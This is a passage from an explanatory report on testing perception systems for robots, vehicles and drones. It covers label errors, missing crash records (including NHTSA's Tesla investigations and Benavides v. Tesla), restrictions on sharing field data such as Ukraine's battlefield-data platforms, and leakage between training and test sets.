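Noisy test labels may be adequate for comparing two versions of a system if the label errors affect both similarly. In the 2026 relabelling study, as with ImageNet, scores changed but rankings stayed largely the same. Measuring an absolute failure rate requires more accurate labels. Labels with a 2% error rate may be good enough to test a detector that misses 20% of kerbs, but they are useless for confirming that another misses only 0.5%.

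### When there is no agreed right answer

If a blurred shape is either a person or a post, one label is correct even if no annotator can tell which. But some choices about how a system should act have no single correct label. A robot at a flooded kerb, with a cyclist approaching and a pedestrian behind, could wait, take a longer route or call an operator. A military vehicle might cross open ground quickly or move slowly under cover. The Department of Defense guidebook warns that requirements for autonomous behaviour are often "subjective, untestable, or poorly defined".

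Suppose the company asks 11 experienced operators about the flooded kerb. Six would wait, four would take the longer route and one would call for help. If the testers store the majority answer as the label, choosing the longer route counts as an error, and an operator picked at random from the panel would have a 55% chance of being marked correct. Six votes out of 11 could also easily be a minority view among all operators. In Penquitt and colleagues' simpler pedestrian question, the 95% interval from 11 answers was about 41 percentage points wide.

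The outcome does not show whether a choice was right either, because a sensible choice can end badly and the log does not record what would have happened after a different choice.

The testers could instead ask the operators which actions they would forbid. If all 11 reject reversing towards the pedestrian, the testers can count that as an error. For the remaining options, they can keep the full split of the operators' answers, report how often the robot chooses each option, and measure delays and near misses separately. The guidebook lists human performance standards among its methods, so testers could compare the robot's results with those of operators in similar situations. The company should decide which actions are forbidden before the test. Otherwise, it may be tempted to excuse whatever its robots did.

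### Auditing a random sample

Checking every label by hand is usually too expensive, as one expert told Saeeda and colleagues. Labelling a random sample a second time costs much less and gives an estimate of label quality for the whole set. Software that flags suspicious labels helps correct them, but it cannot provide this estimate because it misses an unknown number of errors.

For the set with 1,000 pedestrians, the testers could draw a fifth of the frames at random. They need whole frames, including those with no labels, because rechecking only the existing boxes cannot reveal missing ones. New annotators label these frames without seeing the first labels or the detector's output, and experts settle any differences.

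On average, the sample contains 200 pedestrians. The original labels miss eight of them, and the detector also misses six of those eight. If the audit finds all eight, the testers can rescore the detector on 200 pedestrians. It finds 190, so its measured recall is 95%, with a 95% interval of roughly 91% to 97%. The original score of 97.9% lies outside that range. (The true interval would be somewhat wider, since pedestrians in the same frame are not fully separate evidence.)

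The audit fails if the new annotators miss the same people that were missed before. For example, if they miss the same six people as both models, they add only two labels. The detector then appears to find 190 of 194 pedestrians, and the audit confirms the false score of 97.9%. The new annotators should therefore work from different evidence where possible, such as later frames, laser measurements or the motion sensor. An automatic check may not be independent enough. The one that Abbaspour and colleagues describe uses SAM, the predecessor of SAM2, so it could repeat the mistakes in labels made with SAM2.

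Hossain and colleagues likewise recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find shared mistakes, and Kim and colleagues advise calibrating each pair of model and judge separately. The delivery company would therefore have to score each new detector on the audited frames, since a new version may share more or fewer mistakes with the labelling model.

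## Events the data do not contain

Checking labels improves only the records a company has. Some events leave no record, and these gaps are rarely random. For example, a robot that falls into a canal uploads nothing, while one that brakes hard for a bird may upload a minute of video.

### Why a record may be missing

Suppose the company has no clip of a robot falling off a kerb in one district during March. The table gives six possible reasons.

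| Reason | How it could happen | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| No capture rule fired | The robot rolls off the kerb and drives on without an unplanned stop. | Recordings of randomly selected deliveries |
| The sensor failed to see it | Spray covers the lens, and the robot clips someone's heel without slowing. | A different type of sensor, or a complaint |
| The link or the robot was lost | The robot lands in deep water, or a van crushes its antenna. | A daily count of robots that stop reporting |
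| Storage was overwritten | The robot saves the clip, then records over it before reaching the depot. | A log of every clip saved, sent and deleted |
| Nobody reported it | A cyclist swerves, falls and goes home. | Hospital, police or insurance records |
| It never occurred | Every robot stopped at the kerb. | Enough recorded deliveries in the same conditions |

Only the last reason is evidence that the robots are safe. If the company confuses it with the others, its safety figures will improve whenever its recording gets worse. A district whose uploads fail would appear to have no incidents. The same confusion can damage training, because developers who label every delivery without an incident clip as good driving will mislabel some unseen failures.

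The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) closed an investigation into Teslas that braked for no apparent reason, citing a low demonstrated hazard. It added that closing the case was not a finding that no defect existed.

### Correcting for selective capture

Capture rules usually prioritise signs of trouble, such as unplanned stops and hard braking. This gives developers the examples of failure they want, but it makes failures far more common in the stored data than on the street.

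Suppose the robots make 100,500 deliveries and brake hard in 500 of them. The company stores all 500 and finds 50 failures. It also stores a random 1 in 100 of the other deliveries, which gives 1,000 records, two of them failures. The combined 1,500 records contain 52 failures, a raw failure rate of 3.5%.

But each stored ordinary delivery represents 100 that the robots made. The two failures therefore represent about 200, and the 1,000 records represent 100,000 deliveries. The weighted rate is

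(50 + 2 × 100) / (500 + 1,000 × 100) = 250 / 100,500 ≈ 0.25%

The raw failure rate was 14 times too high. In general, each record gets a weight of 1/*π*, where *π* is the chance that the capture rules would store that delivery. The estimated failure rate is the total weight of the failures divided by the total weight of all records.

Weighting also puts about four-fifths of the failures on deliveries without hard braking. Developers would never see these failures if hard braking were the only trigger. That estimate depends on just two records, so the 95% interval for the overall failure rate is wide, from about 0.07% to 0.8%. If the company stored 1 in 10 ordinary deliveries, it would expect about 20 failures among the stored records, and the interval would narrow to roughly 0.17% to 0.36%.

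The raw rate can fall even when the robots are no safer. Suppose the next software version brakes more gently, so only 250 deliveries trigger the hard-braking rule, with 25 failures among them. The other 25 failures now happen on ordinary deliveries, of which the company stores only 1 in 100. The raw rate drops to about 2.2%. The weighted rate stays at 0.25% on average, because the total number of failures is the same.

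The company can calculate these weights only if it stores the capture rule and its sampling rate with each record. If the rate changes from 1 in 100 to 1 in 50 halfway through a month, clips from before and after the change need different weights. Weighting cannot account for deliveries that had no chance of capture. If the robots stop recording when their batteries are low, the stored data contain no information about driving on a low battery.

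### Crashes missing from Tesla's telemetry

A car maker may not know what share of crashes its capture rules catch. According to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), which covers its investigation of Tesla's Autopilot driver-assistance system, a Tesla can report a crash only if it has a mobile signal and its antenna still works after the crash. Even then, Tesla mostly receives data on crashes that set off a pyrotechnic device, such as an airbag, a seat-belt tensioner or the bonnet mechanism that protects pedestrians.

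In US data for 2021, only 18% of police-reported crashes involved an airbag deployment, which suggests that Tesla's telemetry would miss most crashes. The share it detects would differ somewhat from 18%, because a seat-belt tensioner firing without an airbag can also trigger a report, and some signals never reach Tesla. NHTSA found crashes with Autopilot engaged that the telemetry had missed, and concluded that the true crash rate was uncertain.

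Tesla usually publishes its crash rates as miles driven per pyrotechnic deployment, both with and without Autopilot. Using the same measure makes the two figures easier to compare, but both exclude crashes without a deployment.

Missing data also limited NHTSA's review. It examined 956 crashes in which Autopilot was initially alleged to be in use, and set aside 131 as indeterminate. For 510 of the 956, it relied mainly on Tesla's written accounts and had videos and logs for only some of them. When videos and logs were missing, it used Tesla's list of the available material to decide how confident to be in its assessment.

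NHTSA found a problem with Autopilot without knowing its crash rate. In 59 of the 109 frontal crashes with enough data to measure, an attentive driver could have seen the hazard at least five seconds before impact. These cases show that drivers using Autopilot had crashes they could have avoided, regardless of how many other crashes went unrecorded, but not how often this happened per mile. NHTSA also declined to rank Tesla against its rivals on report counts alone, because most rivals learned of crashes mainly from customers' claims.

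### Estimating incidents that two sources missed

A second source of reports can help a company estimate how much its capture rules miss. Suppose the robots' onboard rules find 60 incidents in a month, people report 50, and 20 incidents appear in both lists. The onboard rules found 20 of the 50 incidents that people reported, or 40%. If they also found 40% of all incidents, then their 60 imply a total of 150:

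60 × 50 / 20 = 150

The two lists together contain 90 different incidents (60 + 50 − 20), so if the estimated total of 150 is right, about 60 appear in neither. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations by marking animals, releasing them and counting how many they catch again. With numbers this small, chance alone could move the estimate by about 40 in either direction.

The calculation assumes that the onboard rules are no more likely to find an incident that a person reported than one that nobody reported. This is often false, because a violent collision both triggers the sensors and attracts witnesses. The table shows how 250 incidents could produce the same totals.

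| Type of incident | True number | Found onboard | Reported by people | In both | Two-source estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent | 40 | 32 | 20 | 16 | 40 |
| Mild | 210 | 28 | 30 | 4 | 210 |
| All together | 250 | 60 | 50 | 20 | 150 |

The combined estimate is 100 too low. It implies that both sources missed 60 incidents, when they actually missed 160. Estimating violent and mild incidents separately gives the right answer in this example, but the company would have to know that violence linked the two sources. The estimate for mild incidents is also fragile, since three matches instead of four would raise it to 280.

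Dependence can also make the estimate too high. Suppose there are 150 incidents, but operators often skip the report when their screen confirms that the robot has saved a clip. If this removes ten of the 20 shared incidents from the people's list, that list has 40 incidents, ten of them shared, and the estimate rises to 240. Poor matching also raises the estimate. If clerks miss five of the original 20 matches, 15 remain and the estimate is 200.

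Both sources may miss some incidents, such as a robot losing power and knocking over a bicycle in an empty street. The overlap between the sources contains no information about these incidents.

EA22-002 shows how much real sources can depend on one another. In its closing summary, NHTSA listed 12 incidents from complaints to its defects office, 259 from the manufacturer, 10 from early-warning reports of deaths and injuries, and 421 from crash reports under a standing order or from the media. NHTSA removed duplicates, which reduced the total from 702 to 467. Manufacturers also write the early-warning reports and many of the crash reports, so a crash that Tesla never heard about could be missing from most of these lists at once. The overlap therefore does not show that few crashes escaped every source.

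### Benavides v. Tesla

A company can also wrongly conclude that a record never reached it. In April 2019, George McGee's Tesla Model S hit a parked car in Key Largo, Florida, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo. In the resulting lawsuit, the plaintiffs asked for the car's "snapshot", a data package that Tesla can use to make a video of what the car's systems detected and did.

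The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025) describes a snapshot of crash data that Tesla said it could not find, although it had been on Tesla's servers since the crash. After a crash, the car's computer normally compresses the snapshot and sends it to Tesla, whose servers unpack it, distribute the files and index them by the identity of the Autopilot computer and by trip. Tesla said that it had searched for both identifiers, found no snapshot and concluded that the car had never sent one. After both sides inspected the car's computers in October 2024, the plaintiffs' experts recovered the whole snapshot and discovered that the car had sent it to Tesla after the crash.

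Tesla had treated a failed search as evidence of a failed upload. A separate log of every package received could have shown whether the upload or only the search had failed, provided that the log did not depend on the same index.

The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding the data and trying to destroy them. Judge Beth Bloom did not find enough evidence of intent, but she called Tesla's failure to locate the data negligent. She ordered Tesla to pay the plaintiffs' related costs but refused to decide the case in their favour as a penalty. According to Singleton Schreiber, a law firm that represented the plaintiffs, a Tesla software manager said at the trial that the data had probably been accidentally deleted or moved, but that he did not know how.

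PC Gamer's *Tesla claimed to have lost key evidence in wrongful death suit*, citing the Washington Post, reports that Autopilot computers at the time routinely uploaded their crash data and then marked the car's own copy for deletion. A robot should not mark its copy for deletion until the company has confirmed that it can find and open the uploaded one.

In August 2025, the jury held Tesla liable for $42.5 million in compensatory damages and $200 million in punitive damages (Insurance Journal, *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case*, 2025). Bloom refused to set the verdict aside (Horvitz & Levy, *Florida district court judge denies Tesla's posttrial motions*, 2026), and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. The plaintiffs told that court that the jury had heard enough evidence of defects and of a misled driver (Curley, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*,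 2026). In November 2026, Tesla was still urging the court to vacate the verdict and blaming the driver's recklessness (Curley, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, 2026). A reversal based on the driver's recklessness would not change the district court's findings about the missing data.

### US crash-reporting rules in 2026

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) took effect in June 2025 and runs until April 2028. It applies only to the manufacturers and operators that NHTSA names. They must report some crashes on public roads within five days of learning of them. These are crashes in which the automation was engaged at any point during the crash or the 30 seconds before it, and in which someone died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, or a vehicle struck a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For automated driving systems,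 which can do all the driving in at least some conditions, the five-day rule also covers crashes in which a vehicle was towed away, and companies must report many less serious crashes monthly.

Two of the definitions include crashes that a vehicle's sensors would miss. A company has "notice" of a crash if it hears about it from any source, including a news report or an unverified complaint, so it cannot ignore a crash just because its telemetry shows nothing. A vehicle can also be "involved" in a crash without touching anything, for example if its braking contributes to a collision between two other vehicles, which its impact sensor would not detect.

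The crash data depend heavily on how companies learn of crashes. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a manufacturer with better telemetry may report more crashes simply because it learns of more. Companies do not have to submit mileage or fleet size, or look for further details after an initial report. NHTSA separately asked Tesla to explain gaps between the dates of crashes and the dates of Tesla's reports, so even a crash that reaches the database may be missing from it for a while.

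NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) estimates about 5,425 crash reports a year for automated driving systems and 3,704 for systems that a driver must supervise, even though the supervised systems are in millions of cars and automated fleets are much smaller. The totals are weak evidence of which type is safer, because automated systems have stricter reporting rules and usually better recording equipment.

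In that May 2026 notice, NHTSA kept the order in its current form and asked the White House budget office to renew its approval to collect the reports. Some commenters wanted NHTSA to collect data on near misses and total mileage, but it refused, saying the order was an early-warning mechanism and not a way to compare technologies. The agency plans to turn the order into a regulation, which would give the public another chance to comment. The Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026), a November overview of the agency's work, lists no change to crash reporting.

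The order covers vehicles built mainly for public roads, so it probably does not apply to pavement robots. The delivery company would have to set its own rules, and could include the near misses and distances that NHTSA leaves out.

### Ways to find what is missing

*Random background recording* is the best way to estimate a general failure rate, because the company knows each delivery's chance of being recorded. The company should select the deliveries before they begin, so that events on the way cannot affect the choice. But random recording finds few rare events. Reflections hide about 22 kerbs a year from the fleet, and a 1-in-100 sample would catch one of these about every four and a half years. The company therefore needs trigger rules as well. Random recording would also store video of many people who had no part in any incident, which may breach legal limits on keeping data.

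*Logs of recording failures* show whether the sample is complete. Suppose the company selects 1,000 deliveries but receives only 970 recordings, two of which contain failures. The failure rate could be anywhere from 0.2%, if all 30 missing deliveries went well, to 3.2%, if they all failed. Finding out whether those robots had a poor signal or never returned would narrow the range much more than a few hundred extra recordings would.

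A robot can number every clip and send the number in a short message before it uploads the video. If clips 41 and 43 arrive without 42, engineers know that one is missing. They can also investigate when a district reports far fewer failures than expected. At a failure rate of 0.25%, a district making 4,500 deliveries a month should have about 11 failures, so if it reports none, a recording fault is more likely than a month without failures. However, the log will still omit any event that the robot's software never noticed.

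*Counts of exposure* record how often a failure could have happened. They might include deliveries, kilometres and kerbs crossed, broken down by software version and weather. The company can collect them for every delivery because they amount to only a few numbers per robot per day. Suppose it knows of 12 failures in the wet and 30 in the dry. If the robots made 6,000 deliveries in the wet and 94,000 in the dry, the failure rate was about six times as high in the wet. The counts also show when an absence of failures is weak evidence. No failures in 40 snowy deliveries would still be consistent with a true failure rate of 7%.

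NHTSA used an exposure count when it closed an investigation of Smart Summon, a feature that moves a parked Tesla without anyone in the driver's seat. According to the electric-vehicle news site Electrek, the agency identified 159 incidents and said that a fraction of 1% of "millions of Summon sessions" had led to one. Many owners may never report a scraped bumper, but even if NHTSA had heard of only one incident in 50, the rate over two million sessions would be about 0.4%, which is still under 1%. The same figures would be much less useful for comparing two versions of Summon, because a small change in owners' willingness to report could look like a change in safety.

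Comparing records with outside reports is the main way to find events that the robot's own sensors missed. The delivery company could match its records by time and place against complaints, insurance claims and police reports, but these may lack the detail needed for a match. When Electrek compared Tesla's crash filings with local news, it found that every outlet covering a motorcyclist's death in Ohio had called the other vehicle "a sedan". Tesla's filing identified it as a Model X with driver assistance engaged, so a search of the news for Tesla crashes would have missed this one.

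## Restrictions on who may use the data

A company may have a complete, correctly labelled record and still not be free to share it with the person who needs it. The footage may be secret, show identifiable people, or fall under a supplier's contract, or the testers may have reserved it for testing. Each restriction excludes different people for a different reason, so a company that marks a clip only as "restricted" is likely to let the wrong person open it.

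### Four kinds of restriction

All four could apply to the wet-kerb clip.

| Restriction | How it could apply | Whom it keeps out | What could end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | The street runs past a naval base. | People without security clearance | The navy declassifies the footage. |
| Personal data | A cyclist's face is visible. | Anyone without a lawful reason to use it | The company deletes the clip or makes the cyclist unidentifiable. |
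| Commercial rights | The camera supplier's contract bars outsiders from seeing raw frames. | Anyone the contract does not cover | The supplier agrees to a wider licence. |
| Withholding for tests | The clip is in the independent test set. | The company's own developers | The testers release it for development. |

A developer might have clearance, be covered by the contract and have a lawful reason to view the cyclist. An employee who checked only those things would hand over the clip, even though the testers need to keep it from developers. The damage also depends on who sees the clip. If a receptionist sees the cyclist's face, the company may have broken privacy law, but the clip is still a good test. A developer who studies the clip spoils the test, even if the cyclist has fully consented and nobody's privacy suffers.

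### Restrictions on copies and models

If a company cuts a still from a clip, blurs a cyclist's face and generates ten versions in different light, the blurring may remove the personal-data restriction. But all ten versions show a kerb from the independent test set, so a developer who trained on them would be using test material. Each copy, label and synthetic version should therefore start with all the restrictions on the records it was made from, and lose one only when a named person decides that it no longer applies.

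Restrictions on data can also apply to models trained on it. The Department of Defense manual requires live fire testing to include *interrogation*, which means querying an AI system to obtain information from it. If an enemy could capture a drone and use its model to learn about the secret footage it was trained on, the model may need as much protection as the footage.

Restrictions also accumulate as records are combined. If a share *r* of clips carries some restriction, a random set of *n* clips contains at least one restricted clip with probability

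1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*

If one clip in 50 is restricted, a set of 100 clips has an 87% chance of containing at least one restricted clip. A company that records restrictions only for whole sets would have to lock most of its sets. If it records them for each clip, it can remove the two or so restricted clips from each set and use the rest.

### Ukraine's battlefield-data platforms

Ukraine has more reason than most countries to find a safe way to share restricted field data. Its drones record combat that no test range can reproduce, but leaked footage could endanger its soldiers.

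In January 2026, Brave1, Ukraine's government-backed defence technology cluster, launched a platform called Dataroom with the American software company Palantir. *Ukraine feeds sensitive military data to Palantir AI for training* (Gosselin-Malo, 2026) describes it as a secure environment where companies train and validate software for interceptor drones, mainly against Shahed-type attack drones. Only Ukrainian companies could use it at that point because the data were so sensitive. They also had to pass a security compliance procedure (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, *Ministry of Defence launches Brave1 Dataroom*). By June, more than 100 companies had access. The news report *Development of interceptor drones* says they worked with visual and thermal recordings of aerial targets, made by various sensors in different weather and at different times of day.

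A second platform, Avengers AI Labs, covers ground targets as well. It comes from the team behind Ukraine's battle-management system, DELTA, which supplies most of its data. In March, the defence minister offered to let allies train AI models on Ukraine's battlefield data without receiving the sensitive material itself, as The Straits Times' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models* reported. The UK signed an agreement on 24 August, and on 25 September its defence ministry invited proposals from companies, up to 12 of which would get access.

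British ministers called their data-sharing agreement with Ukraine a world first, although Antoniuk (2026), in *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI*, notes that Ukraine had announced a similar partnership with Germany in April. Livingstone (2026), in *Ukraine's deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*, explains that the British agreement differs because Ukraine had shared combat data with allies before but had never given a foreign country access to its machine-learning infrastructure.

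The agreement also covers what partners make from the data. In the UK government's *Joint Declaration of Intent*, the two countries say they will extend the partnership's outputs to trusted allies "by mutual agreement". One pilot project uses Ukrainian data to turn buried fibre-optic cables into sensors that guard British defence sites, and the UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning technology* suggests airports, prisons and railways as later customers. A railway operator would receive the trained product but none of the original data, so it could find out how it may use the product only if someone had attached the restrictions to the product as well as to the data.

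### Training without taking the data away

British companies work inside a secure perimeter and cannot download the dataset, according to Livingstone. Ukraina.ru's *Шесть миллионов кадров* (2026) ("Six million frames") gives the most detailed public account of the process. In that account, a developer uploads its model's design, trains the model on the closed dataset and takes away the *weights*, the numbers the model has learned. Ukraina.ru is a Russian outlet hostile to the Ukrainian government, so its account needs caution, but on this point it is consistent with Ukrainian officials' statements that the data stays inside the perimeter.

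This arrangement deals well with secrecy and ownership. Companies never hold the five million frames, so a careless one cannot leak them, and Ukraine can end a partner's access without recovering copies of the dataset. But Ukraine cannot recall model weights that a partner has already taken away, or any information they contain.

Nor does the perimeter keep any data fresh for testing. A developer who can run a model on every frame can tune it to every frame, whether the frames are on the developer's disk or the ministry's. To keep test data independent, the platform's operator would need a second barrier inside the first. It could put some frames where no developer can see them or train on them, run finished models on those frames and return only scores. (It would also have to limit how often it did so, because repeated scores can guide development.)

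Protecting the data can also make them harder to use for testing. Livingstone reports that Ukraine anonymises the data but does not specify which details it removes. If it removes the place and time, a tester may be unable to tell whether 50 frames show 50 tanks or one tank filmed 50 times.

### Does Ukraine withhold anything for testing?

The public documents do not mention Ukraine withholding any part of either dataset from developers. The Ukrainian ministry says that companies use Dataroom to "train, test, and validate" models. The UK Ministry of Defence's *British companies to access prized Ukraine data to develop AI drone swarms* says that the Avengers database "is used to develop, train and evaluate AI models". Both descriptions could apply whether developers test on frames they can study freely or the ministry keeps a separate test set.

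Ukraine may have such a set without announcing it, since a defence ministry has little reason to publish its test methods. But without evidence of one, outsiders should be careful with performance claims. According to Antoniuk, Ukraine's defence ministry has said that systems trained on the Avengers data analyse more than 100,000 drone video feeds a month and help to identify about 70% of enemy targets in real time. The 70% figure could be impressive under combat conditions, but its meaning depends on how the ministry counted the targets that nobody found and whether the systems had trained on any of the footage used to measure them, which press reports don't explain.

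*UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification* (Rozouvan, 2026) reports, citing a defence source, that Britain might use the data for target identification and decision support. A mistake in these uses could kill someone, so accuracy will matter a great deal to the partners.

Ukraine already has a simple way to create independent test data, because it delays releasing footage to protect soldiers who are still fighting. With a four-week delay, for example, the ministry would always hold four weeks of footage on which no company using the platform has trained, and could score a finished model on that footage before releasing it to the companies. The new footage might still resemble the old, since the same vehicles may be fighting over the same villages. But the test would show how each model performs on later events, which is close to what the model's users want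 to know.

### Who may see the training data

Testers have to check that a test set shares nothing with the training data, because developers would see the test set if they did the comparison. The Department of Defense manual therefore requires the program manager, the official in charge of acquiring the system, to ensure that testers have access to the training data, its metadata and the model's technical specifications. Testers must withhold their own test datasets. They do this with a "trusted agent", similar to a neutral custodian, who helps maintain the datasets.

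The program manager must also make the "associated data rights" available. Testers may need these rights as well as a copy of the data, because a licence could let them examine a vendor's data for one purpose but forbid them to compare it with anything else.

These clauses bind the Pentagon and not its suppliers, so a vendor has to share its files only if its contract requires it. The manual tells test organisations to work with the program manager on contract terms that would give them access to the developer's computing environment, datasets, trained models and training methods. This lets testers influence the terms before the contract is signed, when the government has the most leverage, but the vendor may still refuse them or ask an unreasonable price.

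The Department of Defense guidebook warns testers that vendors may call key data proprietary and refuse to share them with independent government evaluators, which can leave the performance of machine-learning components unknown. The guidebook itself does not give testers the authority to demand the data. Even when vendors share data, they may use their own labels and formats, which can make the data hard to compare with a test set.

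A vendor can reasonably refuse to show testers its training data. The data may be its most valuable asset, and the same testers may work with its competitors next month. Testers then have weaker ways to check whether test recordings were used in training. The vendor could give them a digital fingerprint of each file, a short code calculated from its contents. Identical files have identical codes, but changing one pixel changes the code, so testers couldn't use the codes to detect that two robots had filmed the same kerb. Testers could also record new material after the vendor has frozen its model, which requires the vendor to disclose only the date of the freeze. No test recording could then have been in the training data, although earlier footage of the same streets might have been.

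A British company that trains on Ukrainian data may be unable to show that data to British evaluators, because the frames stay inside Ukraine's platform. The evaluators would have to work there too, or ask Ukraine to check for overlap on their behalf. The two governments' declaration lists "joint assurance" as an area of cooperation, which could cover such checks, but it doesn't define the term. The declaration also commits both sides to respect each other's sovereignty over data, and it is not legally binding.

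### When the night footage is classified

Suppose a military drone flies 40% of its missions at night. Its thermal footage would reveal the sensor's range, so the military classifies all of it. The testers have no clearance, so their test set contains only daylight footage. The drone's software detects 95% of vehicles in that set, but this figure doesn't cover the night missions.

If the software finds 95% of vehicles in daylight and 70% at night, and 60% of missions take place in daylight, the overall figure is 85% (0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 70%), assuming each mission involves about the same number of vehicles. Testers who have only daylight footage cannot calculate this. They don't know the night figure, so the overall figure could be anywhere between 57%, if the software finds nothing at night, and 97%, if it finds everything. More daylight footage or weighting would not narrow that range.

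Testers can cite the Department of Defense manual to reject test data that poorly represent the environment where the system will operate, because its example criteria for an adequate test include a measure of how closely the data match that environment. The manual also applies to systems under special access controls, so secret programs are not exempt from testing.

It is usually best to have testers with clearance run the software on the night footage in a secure facility. If the developers have no clearance, they have never seen the footage, so it could make a better independent test set than the daylight material. The score might also be secret, since an enemy could use it to learn when the drone sees badly. In that case the testers could report only whether the software met a threshold chosen in advance.

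Without cleared testers, the program could stage night scenes on a range. These would show whether the sensor and software work in the dark, but not how a real enemy hides there. If it does not stage them, the release decision should cover daylight flights only. In either case, the test report should state that night performance is untested, even if it cannot explain why, because a reader who sees only "95% of vehicles" will assume that the figure includes night.

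### When someone asks for a test record to be deleted

The cyclist in the wet-kerb clip asks the company to delete it. The testers have frozen the contents of the independent test set so that they can compare successive versions of the software on the same clips.

The freeze is the company's own rule and does not override the law. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, the company must erase personal data if the person it concerns asks, unless an exception applies. One exception covers data needed for legal claims, which could apply if the cyclist was hurt.

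A clip used to test a robot's kerb detector may not need to show the cyclist. Blurring the cyclist's face may not be enough to prevent identification, because the record gives the junction and the time to the second, and a neighbour might recognise the bicycle. Removing the whole figure would protect the cyclist better and might not affect the kerb detector at all. The testers can check by running the current version of the detector on the clip before and after the edit. The edited clip would be useless for testing whether the robot notices cyclists.

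If the company deletes the clip, the testers should also remove it from the earlier versions' results before comparing those with a new version's. They can do this without rerunning anything if they stored a separate result for each clip. One deletion hardly changes the score on a set of 400 clips, but it could matter a lot among the testers' 11 clips of kerbs with a hidden edge. If the detector failed on two of the 11 and one of those two is deleted, its failure rate falls from 18% to 10%.

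Repeated deletion requests cause a larger problem because they are unlikely to be random. People whom a robot has frightened or knocked over have more reason to ask for deletion than people who walked past it. Suppose the detector fails on 40 of 400 clips, and the company then deletes 20 clips on request, including 15 of the failures. The failure rate falls from 10% to 6.6%, although the detector hasn't changed. The testers could limit this by replacing each deleted clip with an unused clip, chosen at random from those showing the same kind of event in similar conditions. They should then give the set a new version number and record how many clips they replaced, without keeping any details of the people who asked.

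The testers also need to handle the request themselves. If customer services asks the developers to search for a cyclist at a particular junction at 18:42, the developers learn what is in the test set. The testers have to find every copy, including backups, stills and the files they sent to annotators.

In one respect, data is easiest to delete from the independent test set, because no model has learned from it. If the clip had been in the training data, deleting the file would leave its effect in every model trained on it, and the surest way to remove that effect would be to retrain those models without the clip.

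## Overlap between training and test data

A model can have an advantage on a test clip it never trained on, because its training data may include the next frame of the same recording, another robot's view of the same event, or clips of the same kerb from the previous week.

Whether such overlap matters depends on what the company wants the test to show. *Leakage* is information shared between development and test that raises the test score but will not be available in the use the score is meant to predict. Abbaspour and colleagues similarly describe it as information that enters during training but is usually missing when the system runs. For example, if the kerb detector has learned where the kerbs are in one street, that knowledge is leakage when the company wants to predict how its robots will do in a town they have never visited. It isn't leakage when the company wants to predict how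 they will do in the same street next month, because the knowledge will still be available. The clips, the model and the score are the same in both cases, so nobody can say whether a test set is free of leakage until someone has stated what the score is meant to predict.

### Forms of overlap in field data

| What the two sets share | How it could happen | What the model could reuse |
|---|---|---|
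| A file | A robot loses its connection and uploads one clip twice under different names. | The exact answer |
| Neighbouring frames | Frame 200 goes to training and frame 201 to testing. | The same answer, moved by a few pixels |
| A drive | Two clips come from one delivery, ten minutes apart. | That day's rain and the dirt on that lens |
| An event | Two robots film the same fallen cyclist from opposite sides. | What happened, and to whom |
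| A place | Robots pass the same kerb every day for a year. | The kerb's position and shape |
| A device or operator | A robot with a scratched lens always works in a street with bad kerbs, or one operator always takes over early. | The scratch as a sign of a bad kerb, or the operator's habits |

*Data Leakage Detection and De-duplication in Large Scale Geospatial Image Datasets* (2023) found considerable duplication, the simplest form of overlap, across the official training, validation and test sets of AIcrowd, a public dataset. Some models reproduced the wrong or incomplete labels of leaked images, which suggests that they had memorized them. If those labels had been correct, the memorization would have looked like accurate prediction.

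Overlapping events are harder to find, because two robots on opposite sides of a street produce pictures of the same event that look nothing alike. Matching them requires comparing the times and places in the records.

ISO/PAS 8800, the road-vehicle standard, lists independence among the properties a dataset should have. Abbaspour and colleagues give two common violations: splitting the frames of one video between training and testing, and drawing both sets from the same streets, weather and traffic. According to *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception* (2026), repeated routes and similar sensor set-ups often produce nearly identical frames in separate recordings. Some development teams log their experiments well but keep poor records of where their data came from, while others control their datasets but have no fixed test set.

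### Why random splitting of frames fails

Developers often pool all their frames and randomly assign 80% to training and 20% to testing, which gives both sets about the same mix of streets, weather and light. This would work well if every frame were independent of the others.

But the minute of video around the wet-kerb fall contains 600 frames at ten frames a second. A robot moving at 1.5 metres per second travels 15 centimetres between one frame and the next. For a test frame in the middle of the clip, the chance that at least one of its two neighbours is in the training set is 1 − 0.2², or 96%. In general, if *n* images are nearly identical and a share *p* of all images goes to training, the chance that a test image has at least one near-copy there is

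1 − (1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1)

With five near-copies and an 80% training share, this is 99.8%. Recording more frames per second makes the problem worse, because *n* goes up.

Developers can measure this overlap as a *leakage rate*, the share of test images that have a near-duplicate in the training set. *E-Waste-Bench* (2026), a collection of photographs of data-centre hardware, reports a rate of 75% for a random split of its images. The rate is zero when each group of near-duplicates goes to only one set. Because the rate counts only near-duplicates, photographs of the same object from different angles could still appear in both sets.

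Splitting by clip instead of by frame keeps neighbouring frames in the same set, but clips of the same place can still appear in both the training and test sets. If 30 of a district's 150 daily deliveries pass a certain kerb and the robots store a clip each time, the company has 900 clips of that kerb after a month. A random split that puts 80% of clips in the training set would train the detector on about 720 of these and test it on the rest. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, count it as a form of leakage when training and test data come from the same parts of a city. They cite Cityscapes as a dataset that avoids this, because its makers assigned each city to just one set.

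### Memorised roads in nuScenes and Argoverse 2

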